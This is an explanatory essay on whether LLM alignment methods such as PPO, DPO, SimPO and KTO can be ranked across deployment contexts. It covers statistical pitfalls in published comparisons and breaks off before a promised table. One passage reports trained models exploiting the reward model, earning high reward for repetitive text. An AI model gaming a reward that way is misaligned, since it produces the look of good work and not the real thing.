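# Whether alignment methods can be ranked across deployment contexts

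## What a ranking of alignment methods claims

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This gives it fluency and a good deal of knowledge, but no particular tendency to do what a user asks, so the raw model may invent facts, produce insults or ignore an instruction. An alignment method is a procedure, used during training or when the model is run, meant to make the model behave as its developers or users intend. The effect can be large. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied one such method to GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model. Raters preferred the answers of a treated model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the untreated model with 175 billion.

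Developers can now choose from dozens of alignment methods, and a paper that introduces a new one usually ranks it above its rivals. The method's inventors also choose the models, data and tests used in the comparison. Li (2026), who put 51 methods into a single codebase for *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, gives this as the reason results from different papers are so hard to compare. It helps to know what the methods do and what "best" could mean before asking whether any ranking holds in other settings.

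### How the methods work

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability that the model gives to those answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors for this and related work, and their SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. SFT is simple to run, but it doesn't show the model any answers to avoid. Most of the other methods start from an SFT model, so methods are often used in sequence rather than as alternatives.

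In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the SFT model writes several answers to a prompt, a person marks which is better, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give better answers higher scores. This step usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers an answer with reward $r_1$ to one with reward $r_2$ with probability $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty grows as the language model moves away from its starting point, because the reward model is only reliable on answers that resemble its own training data.

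PPO and GRPO are two algorithms for that last step. Both need a way to tell whether a score is good for a given prompt, since some prompts are easier than others. PPO usually trains an extra network to predict the expected score, and it clips each update to limit how far a single batch can move the model. GRPO doesn't use the extra network. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes it as sampling a group of answers to the same prompt and raising the probability of those that beat the group's average. REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative, has no clipping. All three are online methods, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just written rather than from a fixed file of answers, as in offline methods.

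Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known offline method. It uses the same comparisons as RLHF but skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the RLHF goal, which is high reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from a reference model, normally the SFT model. Mathematicians already knew the ideal solution: a model that gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Write $h(y)=\log\pi(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ for the rise in an answer's log-probability since the reference model. Take logarithms of the ideal solution, rearrange, and the reward appears in terms of the model itself:

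$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\bigl(h(y)+\log Z(x)\bigr)$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to work out. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) with no separate reward in it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,h(y_w)-\beta\,h(y_l)\bigr)$$

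Here $y_w$ is the better answer of a pair, $y_l$ the worse one, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all pairs, while the $\pi$ inside $h$ is now the model in training. The bracket takes how much more likely the better answer has become since the reference model, subtracts the same figure for the worse answer, and scales the difference by $\beta$. The loss is higher when the result is small or negative. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the better answer by 2 and lowers that of the worse by 3, then with $\beta=0.1$ the bracket is 0.5 and the loss falls to about 0.47. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly change its parameters more than pairs it already ranks correctly. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens the procedure to supervised learning, and in practice it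 runs much like SFT on pairs.

Each DPO variant changes part of this recipe. IPO replaces the logistic curve with a square, so that the model aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever larger one. KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *KTO*) needs only a label of good or bad on each answer, rather than pairs of answers. SimPO (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024, *SimPO*) drops the reference model, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), and requires the better answer to lead by a set margin. ORPO adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss, so that one stage of training can cover both SFT and preference learning. Papers also give different formulas for the same method. Li writes IPO's target gap as $1/(2\beta)$, while the version in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) works out to $1/\beta$, so anyone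 who copies a value of $\beta$ from one to the other trains towards a different target.

Best-of-N sampling does not change the model. The model writes N answers to each query, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. Rafailov and colleagues tested N up to 128 on dialogue and found that the gains levelled off. They considered the method impractical even for moderate N because the extra computation is repeated for every query. Raheja and Pochhi restate an earlier finding that true quality rises with N and can then fall, as the selection starts to favour answers that the reward model overrates.

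Developers can also correct a model at the time of use with instructions or worked examples in the prompt, a list of blocked words, or a second, usually smaller model that steers the choice of each word. These methods are easy to try. In the ratings that Ouyang and colleagues collected, their largest RLHF model won 85% of comparisons with plain GPT-3 and 71% of comparisons with GPT-3 plus examples in the prompt, so prompting alone closed some of the gap. Some methods combine training with correction at the time of use. Conditional SFT, for instance, trains the model on answers marked as good or bad, and the developer then adds the "good" marker to every query.

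### What a deployment context contains

A deployment context is the set of conditions under which someone uses a method: the base model (the model they apply it to) and its size, the training data, the task, the users, the stakes and the budget. Each condition can plausibly affect how methods compare, and the method papers already contain evidence for several of them.

A ranking can depend on model size. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared four methods on models from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters and found statistically significant differences only at 13 billion and above, so a ranking of those methods on smaller models would have reflected noise. Song argues that results depend on the data as well as the loss, including who or what wrote the candidate answers, who judged them and what form the judgements took in training. The task matters too. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two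 public collections of language tasks, the resulting models won only 27% and 30% of comparisons with a baseline on real customer prompts, while their RLHF model won 73%. As for users, the same team wrote that they had aligned GPT-3 to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their own contractors and researchers.

The stakes determine how much one dangerous answer should count against many slightly better ones, which an average score does not show. The budget must cover training and, separately, each query, so best-of-N may suit a service with few queries but be too expensive for one with millions.

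A score is hard to use without its context. Raheja and Pochhi's summary table lists SimPO at 31.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test, for "Llama-3-8B". That matches neither of the two figures for the model in Meng and colleagues' main results, which are 22.0% when they started from the raw version and 44.7% when they started from the version its developer had already tuned to follow instructions.

The papers behind DPO, KTO and SimPO show how far apart the contexts of published rankings lie:

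| Paper | Base models | Preference data | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues (DPO) | GPT-2-large, GPT-J, Pythia-2.8B | Film reviews, Reddit summaries, Anthropic's assistant dialogues | A sentiment classifier; GPT-4 as judge |
| Ethayarajh and colleagues (KTO) | Pythia 1.4B–12B and Llama 7B–30B; later Mistral-7B and Llama-3 | For Pythia and Llama, a mix of three sets, Anthropic's among them | GPT-4 as judge, against human-preferred answers; reasoning tasks |
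| Meng and colleagues (SimPO) | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B | UltraFeedback prompts, some with newly generated answers | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench |

There is some overlap, but nobody could take the winning margins from the three rows and line them up.

### Three meanings of "best"

$S(m,c)$ is the score of method $m$ in context $c$. The score might be a win rate (the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's), a share of correct solutions, or a weighted combination of several goals. When people can't agree on the weights, a Pareto front has to replace the single ranking. A method is on the front if no other method scores at least as well on every goal and better on at least one.

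"Method $m$ is best" can then be a universal claim, that $S(m,c)>S(m',c)$ for every rival $m'$ and every context $c$. It can be an average claim, that $m$ has the highest value of $\sum_c w_c\,S(m,c)$, where each weight $w_c$ is how much context $c$ counts and the weights sum to 1. Or it can be a local claim, that $m$ has the highest score in one named context.

The universal, average and local claims need very different evidence. A single solid counterexample refutes the universal claim, but no finite set of experiments can prove it, because there is always another model or task to try. The average claim can be true despite counterexamples, but it is meaningless until someone states the weights. The local claim is the easiest to establish, but it doesn't support any conclusion about other contexts.

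Authors do not always say which kind of claim they are making. Meng and colleagues write that SimPO "consistently and significantly outperforms existing approaches", which sounds close to universal, at least for offline methods and chat tests. Raheja and Pochhi recommend SimPO as the default for most practitioners with moderate computing power and reasonable data. This is a claim about average performance, but they do not say how they weight the contexts. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that no loss in the family they studied, which includes DPO and their own KTO, is universally superior.

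### Interaction, rank reversal and tie

It helps to split a measured score into parts:

$$S(m,c)=\mu+a_m+b_c+g_{mc}+\varepsilon$$

The constant $\mu$ is the overall average score. The method effect $a_m$ is how far method $m$ is above or below that average across contexts, and the context effect $b_c$ is how easy context $c$ is across methods. The interaction $g_{mc}$ is how much higher or lower method $m$ scores in context $c$ than the sum of those three terms, apart from the noise $\varepsilon$, which comes from random choices in training and the limited number of test prompts. All three claims are about the score without the noise.

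Subtract the score of method B from that of method A in the same context, and $\mu$ and $b_c$ drop out. So a harder test that lowers every method by the same amount cannot change the order. Only the interaction can do that, or the noise can appear to. Here is an invented example, with noise left out:

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Method B | 56 | 64 | 60 |
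| Lead of A | 4 | 16 | 10 |

The method effects are +5 for A and −5 for B, so A leads by 10 points on average. The interaction subtracts 6 points from that lead in context 1, leaving 4, and adds 6 in context 2, making it 16. This interaction is large enough to make A's lead four times as big in one context as in the other, but A still wins in both, so the universal claim for A holds over these two contexts.

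Now suppose that B had scored 68 in context 1 and 52 in context 2. Its average is still 60 and the method effects are unchanged, but A now loses the first context by 8 points and wins the second by 28. This is a rank reversal if both differences are larger than chance explains. The universal claim fails only when there is a reversal. The claim that A is better on average still holds when the contexts are weighted equally, but it fails once context 1 carries more than about 78% of the weight.

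A paper may report a "significant interaction between method and context" when only the size of a method's lead changes, which gives no one a reason to choose a different method. The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of the score. Leads shrink near 100% because there is little room left to improve, and a different scale can remove that kind of interaction. A reversal, where two methods swap places between contexts, remains under any change of scale that preserves the order of the scores.

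There are reasons to expect the gap between two methods to depend on the context. Raheja and Pochhi restate a theorem about coverage, which is how well the training data represents the answers a model might give. Under the theorem's assumptions, offline methods such as DPO need data that covers the answers of every model that training could produce, while online methods such as PPO need data that covers only the best model's answers. If that carries over to practice, PPO's lead over DPO should grow as the data gets narrower. The theorem doesn't settle whether DPO ever does better than PPO.

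Li reports a case where the ranking of two methods reversed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, SimPO scored 38.7% and SFT 54.4% with a 1.5-billion-parameter base model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO scored 85.8% and SFT 76.4%. Both gaps are much too large to be due to chance in the choice of test questions. However, Li trained all the parameters of the smaller model but only a small set of added parameters for the larger one, so the two contexts differ in more than size.

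Many apparent reversals are ties, meaning that the difference between the two methods is too small to separate from chance with the data at hand. A tie does not prove that the methods are equal, and more data may break it. For example, in Meng and colleagues' results on Arena-Hard, a test of 500 technical prompts with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, SimPO beat a DPO variant called CPO in three of four settings. In the fourth, which used the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, CPO's win rate was 22.6% and SimPO's was 21.0%. If each prompt is an independent win or loss, a win rate near 22% on 500 prompts has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of almost 2 points, so this 1.6-point gap is a tie.

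Even if more prompts confirmed CPO's lead, the metric could still be the cause. CPO's answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's on average, and Meng and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favours longer answers because it has no length penalty. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, SimPO led CPO 32.1% to 23.8% in the same setting.

### Measuring agreement between two orders

With more than two methods, two contexts can agree about some pairs and disagree about others. Kendall's tau puts a number on this. Take every pair of methods, count the pairs that both contexts put in the same order ($C$) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders ($D$), and divide the difference by the number of pairs:

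$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical orders give 1, fully reversed orders give −1, and an even split gives 0. Four methods from Meng and colleagues' Arena-Hard results, for two base models, serve as an example:

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 10.4% (1st) | 15.9% (2nd) |
| IPO | 7.5% (2nd) | 17.8% (1st) |
| ORPO | 7.0% (3rd) | 10.8% (4th) |
| KTO | 5.6% (4th) | 12.5% (3rd) |

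Four methods make six pairs. On both base models, DPO and IPO each rank above both ORPO and KTO, so four pairs have the same order. The order of DPO and IPO reverses between the base models, as does the order of ORPO and KTO. This gives $\tau=(4-2)/6$, or about 0.33.

A tau of 0.33 is low and could easily arise by chance. With only four methods, 9 of the 24 possible orders agree with the Mistral order at least this well, so a random order would reach 0.33 more than a third of the time. Tau also gives a swap of the top two methods the same weight as a swap of the bottom two, though someone who will deploy a single method cares mostly about the top of the ranking.

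The larger problem is that the formula counts every gap as a real difference. By the same rough calculation as before, none of the four gaps behind the two swaps reaches two standard errors (the widest, DPO over IPO on Mistral-7B, is 2.9 points with a standard error of about 1.8). The order of DPO and IPO might really change between these base models, or the two methods might be tied on both. A version of the statistic called tau-b allows for ties, but deciding which pairs are tied requires error bars or repeated training runs. Meng and colleagues' main results have one score per method and setting.

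## Making a fair comparison between two methods

To find out which of two alignment methods works better in a given context, a developer has to train a model with each and test both. The result means little if one method had a better starting model, better data or more careful tuning, or if the test was too small to tell a real difference from a tie. Two large studies show how much work this takes. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) trained Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model more than 3,500 times to rank the common methods. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) used about 651 GPU-days (days of work by a single graphics processor) to compare DPO with seven other offline methods.

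### The same model and data

Both methods have to start from the same model and learn from the same preference data. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train one 13-billion-parameter model, TÜLU 2, on 14 different preference datasets, and its average benchmark score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. They also trained with PPO on five of these datasets, where the average gap between the two methods was 0.7 points. Researchers who test a new method on better data than its rival had could easily report a lead ten times larger than the method itself produced.

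"The same data" is harder to define when one of the methods is online. Ivison and colleagues gave PPO and DPO the same labelled comparisons, but PPO also learned from answers it generated during training. This is fair if labels are the scarce resource, but less fair if computing power is, since PPO uses much more of it. Ivison and colleagues did not measure how much more.

Two papers may also use the same name for different procedures. Spangher and colleagues tested an online version of DPO, which collects new preferences during training, so its score is weak evidence about ordinary, offline DPO.

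### Equal tuning

Every method has hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the model). Trying many settings for a new method and only a few for its rival can easily produce a false winner. This happens even if the settings make no difference, because the developer keeps the best of several noisy scores. Suppose each score has an independent chance error with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. On average, the best of 27 equally good settings looks about 7 points better than it really is, while the best of three looks only about 3 points better. The method tried with 27 settings therefore appears to lead by about 4 points when the two methods are equal.

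Giving both methods the same tuning budget removes the advantage one would get from more tuning, but scores can still be inflated if the developer chooses settings on the same prompts used to measure the final score. To remove this inflation, the developer can choose the settings on one set of prompts and measure the final score on another.

For each algorithm, Spangher and colleagues tried three learning rates, three weights for the penalty on drifting from the starting model, and two or three values of a setting specific to that algorithm. This gave 18 combinations for two of the algorithms and 27 for the others. The team picked the best runs by reward and by word overlap with reference texts, and only then measured win rates, which should limit how much the selection inflated those rates.

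Even so, trying the same number of settings for each method may not make the comparison fair. Most of the best runs used the lowest learning rate in the grid, so an even lower rate might have worked better, and it might have helped some methods more than others. Some of the best learning rates the paper lists are not in the grid it describes, so the actual search must have differed from the description. Spangher and colleagues accept that careful work on a single algorithm might get better results than their broad survey.

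Gorbatovski and colleagues equalized the training setup as well as the number of settings. ORPO and ASFT are related one-stage methods with no equivalent of DPO's $\beta$, so the team gave both a separate SFT stage and a $\beta$. They then searched at least six values of $\beta$ for each of the eight methods, in most cases with three or four learning rates.

Adding a separate SFT stage greatly improved ORPO's results. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, one-stage ORPO scored 14.8% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.4% for DPO. With a separate SFT stage, ORPO scored 24.1%. The standard errors are a little over 0.8 points each, so ORPO went from clearly worse than DPO to about equal. In a later experiment with more SFT data, tuning $\beta$ added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

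However, ORPO's main attraction is that it needs only one training stage. The equalized comparison shows which loss helps a model learn more from pairs of answers, but the 14.8% is still the relevant result for a developer who wants to train in a single stage.

The methods were still not tuned equally. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the team tried only one learning rate for SimPO, because they used the settings its inventors recommend. DPO and IPO did best on that model at the highest learning rate tested, so a higher rate might have raised their scores slightly.

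### Several seeds

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. Two runs of the same method with different seeds produce different models, so a single run of each method can't show whether the method or the seed caused a gap. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the score between runs of one method, and $\delta$ the smallest difference between methods that would matter to the developer. The number of runs needed for each method is roughly

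$$n\approx\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a true difference of size $\delta$. If $\sigma$ is 1 point, detecting a 1-point difference takes 16 runs per method, and a half-point difference takes 64. For a 2-point difference the formula gives four, but five or six is more realistic because the developer also has to estimate $\sigma$ from those few runs.

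Adding test prompts does not reduce the variation between seeds, and adding seeds does not make up for a small set of prompts if every run uses the same ones.

Large comparisons rarely repeat their training runs this often. Spangher and colleagues don't mention repeated seeds. Their grids account for fewer than 1,500 of the 3,500 runs, and they don't explain the rest. Gorbatovski and colleagues report standard deviations over four seeds for their mathematics tests. But they also report one for the untrained base model, which suggests the seeds changed how the models sampled their answers, not how they were trained.

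As a partial substitute, Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged the three best settings of each method. ORPO ranked first with the 8-billion-parameter model because of one good run, which scored 28.3%. Its three best settings averaged only 25.7%, below the averages of DPO, IPO and SimPO.

### A judge of known accuracy

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so most comparisons use an LLM judge, a language model that decides which of two answers is better. The judge makes mistakes, and these usually make a lead look smaller. Suppose that the judge is right with probability $q$, whichever method gave the better answer. A true win rate $p$ then appears as

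$$p_{\text{obs}}=qp+(1-q)(1-p)=(1-q)+(2q-1)\,p$$

Spangher and colleagues compared each trained model with the SFT model on 200 prompts, and put the accuracy of their judge at 70%. With that judge, a true win rate of 60% appears as $0.3+0.4\times0.6$, or 54%. The standard error with 200 prompts is about 3.5 points, so nobody could tell this lead from an even split. The number of prompts that gives 80% power is

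$$N\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{4\,(2q-1)^2\,(p-0.5)^2}$$

| Accuracy of the judge | Prompts needed if the true win rate is 60% | Prompts needed if it is 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 780 |
| 90% | 310 | 1,200 |
| 80% | 550 | 2,200 |
| 70% | 1,200 | 4,900 |

Spangher and colleagues chose 200 prompts based on a power calculation with a target of 80%. They do not state the difference they wanted to detect, but 200 prompts give 80% power if the true win rate is 60% and the judge is always right. If the judge is right 70% of the time, the power falls to about 20%.

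All of this assumes that the judge's errors are symmetric and equally common on every prompt, which the paper's own results put in doubt. Under this assumption, a method that won on every prompt should score 70% with a judge that is 70% accurate. GRPO scored 75% on summaries. Chance could explain the extra 5 points, but three other methods scored 69%, which would mean that they truly won on almost 98% of prompts. It seems more likely that the judge is more accurate when one answer is clearly better, or that it favours something the trained models have in common.

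Asymmetric errors are more dangerous because they can create a false lead. A judge might be right 80% of the time when method A gave the better answer and 60% of the time when method B did. If the methods are equally good, the judge's average accuracy is 70%, but it will report that A wins 60% of the time. Using more prompts would make this false result look more certain without correcting it.

A preference for longer answers is a well-known source of such errors. AlpacaEval 2 therefore reports both a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which estimates what the win rate would be if length had no influence. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' 2026 results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the correction added 2.0 points to SimPO's score, 3.8 to IPO's and 4.5 to NCA's (another offline method). SimPO led IPO by 1.2 points before the correction and trailed it by 0.5 after. Both gaps are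 effectively ties, but if a table showed only one of the metrics, the choice of metric would determine which of the two methods ranked higher.

The choice of test had a larger effect with Mistral-7B. IPO beat SimPO 24.5% to 23.1% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, while SimPO beat IPO 22.3% to 15.9% on Arena-Hard, which does not correct for length. The two tests also use different prompts, so length may explain only part of the reversal.

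A judge may also favour a style, such as headings and lists, or the answer shown first. Showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results corrects for the order effect. To check for other biases, the developer can have people label a sample of the pairs and see whether the judge's errors favour one method. The judge's accuracy may differ between goals such as helpfulness and safety, so one overall figure is not enough.

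The reward model used in training should not also judge the comparison, because training can teach a model to exploit the reward model's flaws. Spangher and colleagues found models that earned high rewards while producing repetitive text, including one answer that only repeated a fragment of a word. A mathematics test with known answers can be scored without a judge.

### Planning the test and correcting for many comparisons

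Before training starts, the developer should write down the main metric, the number of prompts and seeds, the smallest difference worth acting on, and the statistical test. Otherwise, they can too easily look at several metrics afterwards and report the one where their preferred method did better.

The plan should also match the question. If the question is whether method A is better than method B, a judge can compare their answers directly. Spangher and colleagues instead compared every method with the SFT model, which saves effort when there are many methods. But comparing two methods this way requires subtracting one uncertain win rate from another. If each win rate comes from 200 prompts and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points.

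Each additional comparison is another opportunity for a false alarm. If two methods are really equal, a test at the 5% level still finds a difference one time in 20. With $m$ independent tests of equal methods, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^m$$

which is already 40% for ten tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with ten tests a result counts only if its p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the methods are equal) is below 0.005. Holm's version is less strict but limits false alarms just as well. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first one that fails.

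Applying this to Spangher and colleagues' ranking first requires the number of algorithms, which the paper reports inconsistently. The number is seventeen in the abstract but sixteen in the introduction and in *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, apparently an earlier workshop version. The table of win rates has eighteen rows. The list of tuned settings has seventeen entries because it counts REINFORCE with and without a baseline (an estimate of the expected score) as one algorithm. The introduction omits two algorithms that are in the table.

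Eighteen methods make 153 pairs. If all of them were equally good, about eight pairs would still differ "significantly" at the 5% level. (The 51 methods in Li's codebase would make 1,275 pairs.) With a Bonferroni correction for 153 tests, a gap has to exceed about 3.6 standard errors, or roughly 17 points here. These are some of the win rates over the SFT model, according to the 7-billion-parameter judge:

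| Method | Summaries of Reddit posts | Helpful and harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| DQN | 35% | 42% |

Best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several sampled answers. DQN is an older reinforcement learning algorithm best known for playing video games. In their abstract, Spangher and colleagues describe IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N as "consistently top-performing". Their conclusion lists a slightly different group, without GRPO.

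The data supports only part of this. On summaries, the first five methods in the table are within 7 points of each other, so their order could be due to chance. IPO is not consistently at the top, because on dialogue it came 13th of 18 and did not measurably beat the SFT model. DPO's 18-point lead over IPO on dialogue just passes the corrected threshold. The two methods tie on summaries, so the gap between them depends on the task, but their order does not reverse. This result rests on one selected model for each method. The evidence against the weakest methods is stronger. DQN lost to the SFT model on summaries by a margin that is unlikely to be due to chance, and it trailed GRPO by 40 points.

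### The differences that remain after equal tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared offline methods using the same stages and similar tuning, and found that the most important remaining difference was whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss, such as DPO's, depends only on the difference between the scores of the better and worse answers. A pointwise loss has a separate term for each answer, so it rewards a high score for the better answer and a low score for the worse one, regardless of the gap between them.

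| Method | Loss | Summaries, 3B model | AlpacaEval 2, 3B model | AlpacaEval 2, 8B model | Mathematics, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 11.4% | 26.8% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 11.2% | 28.2% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 10.7% | 28.3% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 10.4% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
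| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 10.3% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 10.6% | 23.2% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 30.8% |

The 3B and 8B models are versions of Llama, the 14B model is Qwen 2.5, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length. With the 3B model, most of the methods score too close together to distinguish. With the 8B model, every pairwise method beats every pointwise one by at least 3.6 points. The four pairwise methods are within 1.5 points of each other, which is close to the standard error of a difference between two of them. SimPO and DPO are tied here, although Meng and colleagues described SimPO's advantage over DPO as consistent and significant.

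To test the grouping, Gorbatovski and colleagues considered all 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four. On each of the four chat metrics for the 8B model, the actual split gave the largest lead of the 70, in favor of the pairwise group. This gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest this test can produce. The team ran the test eight times, on four metrics for each of two models. A Bonferroni correction for eight tests would require a p-value of 0.006, so no result could have passed.

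Better evidence comes from experiments that changed only the type of loss. The team used the scoring formulas of two further methods, AlphaPO and a version of f-DPO, in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. On mathematics with the 14B model, the pairwise version of AlphaPO scored 31.6% and the pointwise version 29.2%. For f-DPO, the scores were 28.4% and 27.5%. With a 7B model, the gaps were only 0.2 to 0.3 points. The grouping also appeared when a different language model scored the 8B models' answers on MT-Bench, another chat test, so it doesn't seem to depend on one judge.

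The team attributes this to some prompts getting higher scores than others, whatever the answer. If the model scores both answers to a prompt 3 points too high, the difference between them stays the same, so a pairwise loss does not change. A pointwise loss also trains the model to correct the overall level, which uses some of its limited capacity. This should matter most for tasks of medium difficulty. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones it can't learn the difficult comparisons under either loss.

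Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this on tiny neural networks, with 1,000 seeds per configuration. The two types of loss were equally accurate when the data contained no such prompt effect. When it did, pairwise losses were more accurate in networks of intermediate size, and the gap closed in larger ones. These results are consistent with the explanation, but a network with a handful of units is very different from a language model. The team also limits its conclusions to offline training on fixed pairs.

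### The dispute over PPO and DPO in 2024

In early 2024, methods without a reward model often led academic benchmarks, while products such as ChatGPT relied on reward models and reinforcement learning. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that this contradiction was partly due to how PPO was usually run. They listed three techniques that PPO needs: putting the advantages (how far an answer's score is above or below expectation) on a common scale, training on large batches, and slowly updating the reference model. Large batches helped most on writing code. According to Ivison and colleagues' summary of the results, PPO did better than DPO on safety and code, and DPO did badly when its training data was unlike the base model's answers.

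Unfamiliar data could cause trouble for DPO because its loss places no direct limit on answers that are missing from the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, each starting with a probability of one third, and the data covers only two of them. Training might lower the better answer to 10% and the worse one to 0.1%, leaving almost 90% for the answer nobody rated. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss still falls from 0.69 to about 0.49. PPO would sample the unrated answer during training and the reward model would score it, although that score could be wrong.

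Ivison and colleagues then compared the two methods on TÜLU 2 with the same labelled data, after tuning both in pilot experiments on two datasets. PPO had the higher average score on all five datasets, by 0.6, 1.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2 points. A paired t-test, which compares the average difference with how much the differences vary, gives $t=3.0$ and a p-value of about 0.04. This agrees with the team's report that the lead is significant at the 5% level, but it is not much evidence, and the average lead of 0.7 points is small for a method that takes far more compute to run.

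The average also doesn't show how much the results differed between datasets. PPO was 2.3 points better on safety, but nearly all of this came from a 12-point lead on one dataset, collected on the public website Chatbot Arena. On truthfulness, PPO was 2.5 points worse on average, ranging from 8 points behind to 2 points ahead. Its lead in coding was more consistent, as it won on all five datasets.

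A third position in the dispute was that PPO is needlessly complicated. According to Spangher and colleagues, the 2024 paper *Back to Basics* found that REINFORCE and a variant of it beat PPO under certain conditions, though with limited tuning. Their own results a year later also favour simpler methods, with DPO leading PPO by 11 points on summaries and 10 on dialogue, each lead a little over two standard errors.

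This result and Ivison and colleagues' do not together establish a rank reversal. The models differ in size, and Spangher and colleagues did not tune PPO's batch size, which Xu and colleagues had found important. Above all, Spangher and colleagues used online DPO. Xu and colleagues had seen a partly online version of DPO outperform the offline version, so the fresh answers may explain DPO's lead better than its loss function does.

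## Scoring methods on several goals and combining the scores

An average score can hide differences that matter to a developer. In Ivison and colleagues' comparison, PPO led DPO on safety but trailed it on truthfulness. Developers who trust these results equally could still choose different methods if they weigh the two goals differently. A ranking over several goals therefore depends on both the scores and how developers combine them.

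### Six methods and five goals

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT, best-of-N, PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on five goals. The paper first appeared in 2025, and its main base model, LLaMA-7B, dates from 2023. PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO all started from the same SFT model and learned from the same mix of ordinary and safety data. Best-of-N used PPO's reward model to choose among 16 answers from the SFT model.

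An LLM judge compared each answer with a reference answer. Factuality is the share of harmless prompts on which the model's answer was at least as accurate and complete as the reference, and conciseness is the share on which it was at least as brief. Proactivity measures whether a refusal of a harmful request also explains the danger or offers a safe alternative. Safety averages a rating of harmlessness, the share of harmful requests the model did not fulfil, and the share of harmless requests it did not refuse. Diversity comes from automatic measures of how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ.

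These are the scores, in per cent, on prompts similar to the training data:

| Method | Factuality | Safety | Conciseness | Proactivity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.0 | 86.0 | 61.2 | 53.9 | 46.9 |
| Best-of-N | 75.6 | 93.8 | 50.6 | 75.0 | 46.9 |
| PPO | 77.6 | 95.9 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 48.0 |
| DPO | 76.5 | 96.6 | 43.1 | 94.0 | 47.4 |
| KTO | 79.7 | 98.0 | 40.1 | 86.3 | 45.9 |
| ORPO | 77.6 | 93.4 | 61.9 | 72.8 | 48.5 |

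And these are the scores on unfamiliar prompts, namely 805 harmless ones from AlpacaEval and 700 harmful ones from a collection called BeaverTails:

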